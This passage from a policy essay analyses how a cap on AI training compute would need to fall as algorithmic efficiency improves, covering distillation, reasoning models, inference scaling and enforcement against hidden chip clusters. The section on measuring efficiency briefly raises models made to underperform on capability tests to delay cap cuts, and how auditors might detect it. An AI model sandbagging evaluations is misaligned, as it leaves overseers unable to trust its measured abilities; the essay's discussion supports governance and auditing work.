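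After Scher published his analysis, one reader objected that the result depended too heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which the reader thought had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher recalculated without them. The average fell to 44 times a year, the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that objection. He still thought that 16 to 60 was too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that 3 was too low for catching up. He predicted a gain of about 13 times over the year to September 2026, and Scher predicted 20.

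It is harder to tell whether an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Both studies by Ho and colleagues assume that it does, and Scher had too little data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. At small scale, the improvements they tested together saved less than a factor of 10. They estimated that all other improvements saved less than another factor of 10, which puts the total under 100-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

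The transformer explained much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that it needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy target, and about a 29th as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2017, the advantage was about 77-fold. Because the advantage grows with the size of the run, developers gained more from the transformer as they scaled up, without needing a new invention. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data.

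A serious weakness in their evidence is that their largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP and they extrapolated to 10^23. They also ran no experiments on better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress. He notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold gains a year the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Both data and scale probably matter, though Ho isn't sure that either explanation fully accounts for the measured gains.

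### Which rate a cap should use

The catch-up rate overstates how fast a cap at or above the largest existing models would have to fall, because it includes gains from distillation. Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP and nobody has trained a larger model. Distillation lets developers match the best model with much less compute, so more organisations will reach that level of capability, but it doesn't improve the best model the cap permits. Epoch AI makes the same point about distillation, using an example in which the largest models so far were trained with 10^25 FLOP.

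The same reasoning applies after a cap has fallen. Models trained before the cut would be larger than any a developer could legally train, and would make good teachers. But the aim is to hold capability at the level those models reached, so a student that only matches its teacher doesn't exceed that level.

For such a cap, the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues is the best guide, because it measures progress among the leading models and tries to leave out distilled ones. It can't do this perfectly, since developers often don't say how they trained a model, but the results were similar with distilled models included. Its ninefold estimate seems more relevant than its sixfold one, because nobody under a cap can make up for worse methods with more compute, so the best model will come from the developer with the best methods. The threefold estimate is too low for a cap that counts post-training,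 unless the critics of the whole approach are right and progress has been much slower than it looks.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in Miotti's treaty and MIRI's draft, is different because dozens of stronger models already exist. Permitted models could improve at something like Scher's rate for a while, then slow down as they caught up with those models. To hold capability at the level 10^24 FLOP produced on the day the cap began, a regulator would have to lower the cap much faster at first.

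### What happens to a cap of 10^27

The table applies the rule to a cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP. The last column shows what happens if nobody lowers it.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 3 years | Effective compute after 3 years if the cap stays at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
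| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^30 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^32 |

If the cap fell by a factor of 3 each year, after three years it would be about the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Over the same period, a factor of 6 would bring it slightly below the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B, a factor of 9 would bring it to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a factor of 60 would bring it to twice the training compute of GPT-2.

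The bottom row is arithmetic, not a forecast. It would require a 216,000-fold gain in three years, and the gain would have to hold in runs the size of GPT-2's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Post-training has added to that, but it seems very unlikely to make up the difference.

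If gains depend on scale, the formula lowers the cap too far. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach's results as gains of 2.5 times a year for the largest runs and 1.5 times for small ones. If a regulator used the 2.5 figure for three years, the cap would fall about 16-fold. If methods at the lower scale improved only 3.4-fold in that time, runs at the cap would have just over a fifth of the effective compute they started with. Gundlach's small runs were far below any cap under discussion, so the real error would probably be smaller, but it would grow with each cut.

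Leaving the cap at 10^27 would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows 30-fold a year without a cap and sixfold with one, which is about half the speed on a logarithmic scale, the better measure of capability. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues gives a similar answer. On its own scale, leading models gain about 0.55 points a year, of which about 0.3 would remain if compute stopped growing. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by about 0.56 points, so a fixed cap would still allow an improvement of that size roughly every two years. This estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

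### Would a cap slow the gains?

The calculations so far assume that a cap wouldn't slow research, though it probably would. Gundlach's results suggest a large effect. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer at ever greater scale, that part would stop when the scale stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 50 adds nothing. Under a formula like this, a fixed cap would eventually hold capability constant without being lowered.

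They also give a reason to doubt that the world works this way. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If a cap held everyone at 10^27, developers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work best at that scale, as academic groups already do with their smaller budgets. Progress might slow for a time while researchers changed direction, and then pick up again.

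A cap on individual runs would not restrict most experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They report similar proportions at Chinese companies. If a cap stopped the final runs and OpenAI moved those chips to experiments, it would have about 11% more compute for experiments. World AI computing capacity is also growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a training cap doesn't limit how many chips a company may own. MIRI's draft is stricter, since inspectors would control every large cluster.

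The size of experiments matters as well as their number. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers under a fixed cap could still test ideas at the largest scale they were allowed to use, which is the only scale they would need. A falling cap would shrink the largest permitted test every year, and any method that works only above the new limit would be useless to them. This is a reason to expect slower gains under a falling cap than under a fixed one.

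Better data is harder for a cap to restrict. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely cause than scale. If that's right, developers could keep improving their data and training problems without increasing the size of their runs.

In the long run, the most important factor would be whether research effort keeps growing. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency eventually grows at a rate proportional to the growth of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI labour. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Suppose a cap discouraged investors so much that effort stopped growing but didn't shrink, and that each unit of effort kept producing the same absolute gain. Efficiency would rise about 4.3-fold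 in three years instead of 27-fold, and a cap of 10^27 would need to fall only to 2.3 × 10^26. Nobody has measured how much a training cap would reduce investment. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can replace computing experiments, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

On balance, a cap would probably slow efficiency gains, but no evidence supports assuming a slowdown of any particular size. A regulator could instead measure the gains by training a test model at the cap each year and comparing it with the previous year's.

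### If AI systems do the research

AI-run research could instead speed up progress, because AI systems that improve training methods produce better AI systems, which can improve the methods again. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined whether this loop could accelerate without any growth in compute. The central quantity in that debate is the return to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When AI systems do all the research, better efficiency also means more or better AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of improvement is larger than the last, and fades if r is below 1, because each round is smaller.

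According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson noted that these estimates assume threefold yearly efficiency gains, which they considered conservative. If the gains are closer to tenfold, r should be higher and an acceleration more likely. Ho accepts this but thinks the estimates also attribute too much progress to research effort, because some of it came from larger training runs. He came to think an acceleration was less likely than he had before, but did not rule it out.

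Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether such an acceleration has already begun. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
- Multiplying efficiency by e adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models with the same method as the 2025 study.
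- The remaining number is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on that index.

The last number must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point, for the loop to sustain itself. To estimate it, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is about 9% per point, so they concluded that the loop isn't yet sustaining itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true number lower still, but they expect the number to rise as models improve.

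That conclusion depends on the threefold estimate of efficiency gains. With a sixfold gain, the same formula lowers the requirement from 15% to about 9.4%, and with a tenfold gain to about 7%, which is below the survey's 9%. This doesn't show that an acceleration has begun, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Even so, the margin of safety is much smaller than the gap between 9% and 15%.

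Direct tests of AI agents doing AI research have had mixed results. In a METR study, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while human contributors kept finding more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce bursts of progress on the parts of training that are easy to check, with each burst stalling when the remaining parts become the bottleneck. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8%.

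If that speed-up applied to efficiency alone, a threefold yearly gain would become a 27-fold one, and a 10^27 cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^25 in one year instead of three. A fixed schedule would not account for this or for a sudden discovery, so the falling-cap formula should divide by the measured gain since the start, not by a fixed g^t.

A falling cap would also weaken the feedback loop in which better methods produce more capable models, which then do better research. If the cap falls exactly as fast as methods improve, the best permitted model stays equally capable, and each model doing research is no better at it than before. Under a fixed cap, those models keep improving and help to find further improvements in methods. Lowering the cap too slowly therefore makes it harder to hold capability constant the following year.

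A training cap doesn't stop a company from running more copies of a permitted model. Cheaper inference and more chips could multiply the number of AIs doing research even if none of them got better. The METR result suggests that extra spending on agents currently brings diminishing returns quickly, but that study tested mid-2026 agents on one narrow task.

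## Reasoning models, distillation and capability that training totals miss

A cap on training compute limits capability only if models trained with less compute are generally weaker. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute. Developers had found ways to add capability after pre-training with little compute, and a single compute total poorly captures the gains from those methods.

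### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. On that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

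Until 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they learned to post-train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pre-training adds $400 million to the cost, while tripling post-training adds $4 million.

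The new methods also let developers cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained for $22 million could match one that cost $202 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and computing power, because experiments on a larger model are slower and good training problems take a while to create. Competition added to the pressure. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

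The comparison is harder to make in FLOP. If GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, it took about 10^26. The usual figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, would then make GPT-4.5 the smaller run, contradicting Epoch AI's conclusion that it was the larger. But analysts estimated that figure from benchmark scores, so it assumes the relationship between compute and ability that is in question. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts GPT-4.5 at ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which fits better. On those numbers, a cap of 1.5 × 10^26 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the better model.

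Pre-training still improved models, but post-training did so with less compute. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters to estimate how much benchmark scores should rise with more pre-training, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend.

Epoch AI expects training compute totals to start growing again. Post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months, by one estimate. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase would clearly raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no reliable public estimate of its compute. If the prediction is right, reasoning methods loosened existing compute limits roughly tenfold, and this was mostly a one-time effect. Yearly efficiency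 estimates already include some of that gain, so a regulator shouldn't count it twice.

### What reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek-V3

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, gives enough detail to work out how little compute this kind of training can take. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, which it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token puts its pre-training compute at 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

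DeepSeek then trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in maths, coding or logic, and a program checked them. Training adjusted the parameters to make successful lines of reasoning more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition for high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

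The run had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the model would have written about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At two operations per active parameter to write each token and six to train on it, that is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pre-training compute. Typical answers were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, so the true figure is probably well below 2%.

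The common estimate that post-training took 20% of R1's compute therefore looks too high, at least for this stage. Post-training may have used a larger share of chip time than of operations, because chips often run far below full speed when they generate text. R1-Zero's training might have fit within the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for post-training, if counted in operations.

DeepSeek built R1 itself in further stages, using more readable examples, ordinary chat data and more reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages.

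| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 43.2 | 49.2 |

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems produced nearly all of the model's maths ability. The later stages mainly made it better at following instructions and answering general questions. DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take too long to run, and it reports no huge improvement over V3 on those tasks.

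A cap that counts post-training, as California's law does for its reporting threshold, would cover this training. The developer does the work on its own chips before release, and an inspector can measure it. But counting it accurately would add only 2% to V3's total for a fivefold rise in its maths score. A separate, much lower limit on post-training handles such large gains from little compute better than a single total does. The mismatch between compute and capability should shrink if post-training grows to use about as much compute as pre-training.

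### More inference from the same model

Part of R1's gain came from longer answers, so it depends on computing that happens each time someone uses the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break regulation by training compute. He cites estimates that tenfold more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and suggests a rule of thumb:

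effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference (four orders of magnitude more), the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or nearly 10^27 FLOP. Using the ends of the range instead of 0.7 gives 10^26 to 10^28. With that much inference, a model at MIRI's cap could perform like one at the 10^27 cap that Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2025.

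Extra inference helps most with problems that need methodical work or have checkable solutions. Many techniques also hit a plateau, and Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference. Developers are raising the plateau, though. OpenAI showed its o3 model still improving at 10,000 times the compute used by o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

The other limit is the compute needed for inference. On Ord's rough numbers for a GPT-4-level model, pre-training takes about 10^25 FLOP and an ordinary answer about 10^15. Using ten thousand times more inference raises one answer to 10^19 FLOP, or nearly three hours on an H100 at 10^15 useful FLOP/s. A million such answers would use as much compute as the pre-training did. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could therefore produce very few of them at once. This limit offers some reassurance to people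 who fear millions of AI workers appearing overnight, but much less to people who fear that a single dangerous design would be enough.

A training cap does not cover the compute used for inference. Adding that compute to the total would not solve the problem, because a model's legality would then depend on how someone used it, and the same model might be lawful for short answers and unlawful for long ones. Ord points out that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, not dangerous uses. He suggests that two thresholds might help, such as 10^26 FLOP for all models and 10^24 for models post-trained to benefit from heavy inference, but he thinks this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

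Another option is to limit inference directly, for example with a speed limit on running models. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys ways to monitor, verify and enforce such rules. It describes an emerging view among governance researchers that training thresholds are still useful for screening models but aren't enough on their own.

Ord's warning has held up well, since reasoning models became the industry standard within a year. His suggestion that pre-training might have topped out at GPT-4's scale has proved less accurate, because xAI trained Grok 4 with about 24 times GPT-4's compute. Still, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

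### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they outperformed their original versions. This is distillation, and it raises the question of whether a student's total should include its teacher's. Suppose that a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, spends 2 × 10^24 generating example answers with it, and then trains a student on them with 10^25. The student's total could be:

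- 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, if only its own training counts;
- 1.2 × 10^25, if generating the examples counts too, as it does in the EU;
- about 5.1 × 10^26, if the teacher's training counts as well.

Under a cap of 10^26, the student is legal on the first two counts and five times over the limit on the third.

Counting the teacher's training compute is the safest rule, but it is hard to apply when the developer hasn't chosen a teacher. DeepSeek says the web pages it collected for V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It says this was unintentional. Under a strict rule, regulators would have to decide whether GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward V3's total, and the same question would arise for almost any model trained on recent web text. A workable rule would probably cover only deliberate distillation, which is difficult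 to prove.

Distillation matters less if every teacher model was trained within the cap, because a student usually catches up with its teacher and goes no further. Teachers that predate the cap are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier capability will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, so strong teachers would be easy to find.

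A distilled model can also surpass the model it learned from. Developers can give a model a lot of inference compute to improve its answers, train a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeat. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Without search, its final network had a rating of 3,055, about that of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, against 3,739 for the earlier program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thinks the same loop might work for language models but might also stall quickly.

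If it did work, the cap could still cover it, because all the computing happens during training. A rule that includes the compute used to generate data and adds up compute across successive models would count every round, but one that treats each round as a new model would miss most of the compute. Distillation is therefore mainly a problem of how compute is counted, except where the teacher model is older than the cap or nobody can trace it.

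### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Before reasoning models existed, the computer scientist Sara Hooker had already argued that compute was the wrong thing to measure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the EU and US thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She had several reasons:

- Small models were overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best models of up to 13 billion parameters went from about 39% to 77% in two years.
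- Better use of a finished model, such as sampling many answers or adding search tools, could bring gains of 5 to 20 times without adding to the training total.
- Risk depends on the whole system. Several weak models working in sequence may be more dangerous than any of them alone.
- Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.
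- The laws left the counting vague. Hooker asked, for instance, how to treat models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

Training DeepSeek-V3, for example, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on its 37 billion active parameters. A regulator who multiplied by all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the compute actually used.

Her point about gains outside training looks much stronger now than it did in 2024. The leaderboard evidence is weaker, because it mostly compares newer small models with older large ones. These comparisons show that training methods improved, which is a reason to lower a cap over time, but they don't show that compute is irrelevant among models of the same age.

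Hooker's remedy was a threshold that adjusts automatically to capture the top 5 to 10% of each year's models on an index of several risk measures. This would work reasonably well for choosing which models to audit. But if it were used to ban training models in the top tenth, next year's top tenth would probably be weaker, and the limit would keep falling whether or not models near it were dangerous.

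### How well compute predicts ability

Later evidence on Hooker's doubts about prediction is mixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% across those from major developers. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each FLOP as those at the 10th.

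They found a much closer link at the frontier, where compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. That matters more for a cap, which has to restrain the best models rather than average ones. But the result depends on compute having grown nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27, some twenty times what tmychow's figure implies. If GPT-4.5 used less compute than that, compute explains less of its score. Their data also count only pre-training and end just as reasoning models were spreading.

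Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how good a model can get with a given amount of pre-training, which is closer to what someone setting a cap needs to know. Using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, they drew a line for each of six benchmarks that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceeded at each level of compute. They then checked whether newer models stayed below the lines fitted to older ones.

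On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models above the line stayed within two percentage points of the expected share. On hard maths problems, the line kept rising. This is probably due to post-training. Models straight out of pre-training were already near the line on knowledge tests but far below it on maths and instruction-following, and R1 fits the same pattern.

The line gives a score of 56% on MMLU-Pro at 10^24 FLOP, while R1's reported score is 84% with 3.3 times as much pre-training compute. Different testing procedures may explain part of that gap, but the line may also be too low for models that reason at length.

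Hooker was therefore too pessimistic about prediction in general. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also reports a simple formula that accurately links training FLOP to benchmark accuracy. But training compute predicts a model's knowledge better than its skill at reasoning that can be checked, and that skill is closer to what worries people about AI that writes software or does research.

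### Why a ban needs a better measure than a reporting rule

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in 2024 that she had misjudged the purpose of compute thresholds. They agreed that later enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but thought compute was still good enough for a first filter. They argued that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its requirements should be. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

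A cap is one of the most burdensome and final requirements, so this defence gives it little support. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) is more explicit and advises against using compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, about four months after their paper, and within a year of that announcement GPT-5 had outperformed a larger predecessor.

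The same measurement error does more damage under a ban than under a reporting rule. A ban prevents anyone from building a harmless model above the line, so no test can clear it. If a reporting rule misses a dangerous model, a regulator can add it by name, as the European Commission can, but a dangerous model that falls below a cap is in effect legal.

A cap would also change developers' incentives. OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training for commercial reasons, without a legal limit. Under a cap, every developer at the limit would have a strong reason to spend on whatever the training total leaves out, so the cap itself would make training compute a worse guide to capability. A reporting threshold has a much weaker effect of this kind, since few companies would redesign a model to avoid reporting it.

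*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly finds little harm in using compute to decide who must register a model, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and adaptable criteria for rules that stop deployment. It also acknowledges that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI risks well. Supporters of a cap can fairly say this still holds for abilities nobody has seen yet.

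They can also answer that a ban doesn't have to sort dangerous models from harmless ones, as long as the limit is low enough to leave a margin. By Ord's rule, the cap would have to be about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to keep models from performing above the level of a 10^27 FLOP run, even with 10,000 times the usual inference. That is close to the 10^24 that Miotti and MIRI chose for other reasons. But it would also ban every new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B, including those that nobody would ever run with that much inference.

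## Arguments for and against lowering a cap over time

The argument for lowering a cap over time is that a fixed cap only delays the systems it is meant to prevent. Suppose efficiency grows sixfold a year, and governments set a cap of 10^27 FLOP because they fear a system that would take 10^29 FLOP to train with current methods. Without a cap, developers whose largest runs grow fivefold a year would build it in about 16 months. Under the fixed cap, they could legally build it in about 31 months, a delay of 15 months. If efficiency grew threefold a year instead, the delay would be about two and a half years.

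Peter Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, the threshold must come down. His definition of such models includes any that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, so a government would have to start lowering the cap well before any permitted model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

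Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A government can search for hidden chips, but it can't make researchers forget a better method. This is a good reason to lower a cap promptly, but also a reason to expect enforcement problems later, because each algorithmic gain pushes the cap closer to a level too low to enforce.

### The limit of monitoring

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave uninspected, need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If the cap fell much below that, a small hidden group could break it within months. A cap that starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of g each year reaches 10^24 after ln(C₀ / 10^24) / ln g years:

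| Efficiency gain per year | From 10^27 | From 10^26 | From 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

These figures may be optimistic. MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and hopes somebody would notice a two-year training run. If authorities could find only clusters of more than 100 chips, the same two-year standard would put the limit at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. With sixfold annual gains, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would reach that limit in 2.8 years, and a cap of 10^25 in about three months.

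Scattered groups could also pool their chips. Five hidden clusters of 16 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five months if they could train one model together efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of uninspected clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks competent opponents might evade the traffic checks. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) suggest in *Is a pause enforceable?* that every such policy may have a "breakdown point", a number of FLOP or chips below which training runs are too small to police.

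However, this problem comes from better training methods, not from lowering the cap. After 3.9 years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, 16 hidden chips could spend two years training a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP at the start, whether or not the cap had changed. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that any compute limit can work for long, rather than a reason to prefer a fixed cap to a falling one.

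Lowering the cap increases the reward for cheating. Under a fixed cap of 10^27 operations, a hidden model trained with 10^24 would have a thousandth of the compute of the best legal models. Under a cap of 10^24, it would match them, and a group that hid 100 chips for two years could use six times the legal limit. The essay *We're not ready* warns that regulation with enough loopholes can become an "honor system", in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development while less worried people race ahead. A cap below the smallest training run that monitors can detect would be such a system.

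Governments could delay the problem by inspecting smaller clusters from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either start large or expand over time. Starting large seems easier, because small clusters get harder to find once many more people own them. To delay the problem further, governments would need to restrict algorithm research. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

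### Measuring efficiency in time

Regulators can't measure a gain in efficiency until somebody has trained a model with the new method. Ho and colleagues, for example, checked their estimates against later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Any delay in measuring a gain leaves the cap too loose. If a gain took six months to show up in test results, and efficiency grew sixfold a year, the cap would allow about 2.4 times the intended effective compute.

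Allowing for uncertainty about efficiency gains can make the cap too strict. The yearly gain for models with the best methods is estimated at ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. A cautious regulator might cut the cap 40-fold in a year to cover the top of that range. If the true gain was ninefold, the best permitted run would have less than a quarter of the effective compute it had the year before.

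In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest using capability tests to set the compute threshold. Evaluators would run a broad set of tests, and an expert panel would meet regularly and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and it does not specify which tests to use.

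Under a rule like this, a developer that reveals a better method brings the next cut forward for itself and everyone else. This gives companies a reason to keep better methods secret or make their models underperform on the tests. Lifland and colleagues consider the same problem for other limits. They think auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it. Auditors would need extensive access to do this.

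MIRI's draft would provide some of that access, because inspectors would see the training code and planned FLOP for every run above 10^22. They could compare an old and a new method at the same scale, which outside researchers can rarely do now. The comparison would still come after the method existed, but perhaps weeks later rather than a year.

A regulator can also correct a cap that is too strict more easily than one that is too loose. The regulator can raise a strict cap, though some products will have been delayed. Under a loose cap, a developer may train a model that, as Barnett points out, nobody could prove had been deleted, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. People who think dangerous models are close therefore have reason to prefer a strict cap, while those who think they are decades away would see little reason to accept a fourfold error every year.

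### Compute overhang and the 2023 debate on pausing AI

A compute overhang builds up when companies keep adding chips while a limit restricts training. If the limit ends, they can use all the chips at once, and AI capabilities may jump. This was a central worry in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether governments should pause AI development.

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten overview of the debate, reports some agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above a certain level, such as those trained with more compute than GPT-4, monitor high-performance chips at home, and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. The debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most people thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next large model anyway,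 and that an overhang could leave the world worse off afterwards.

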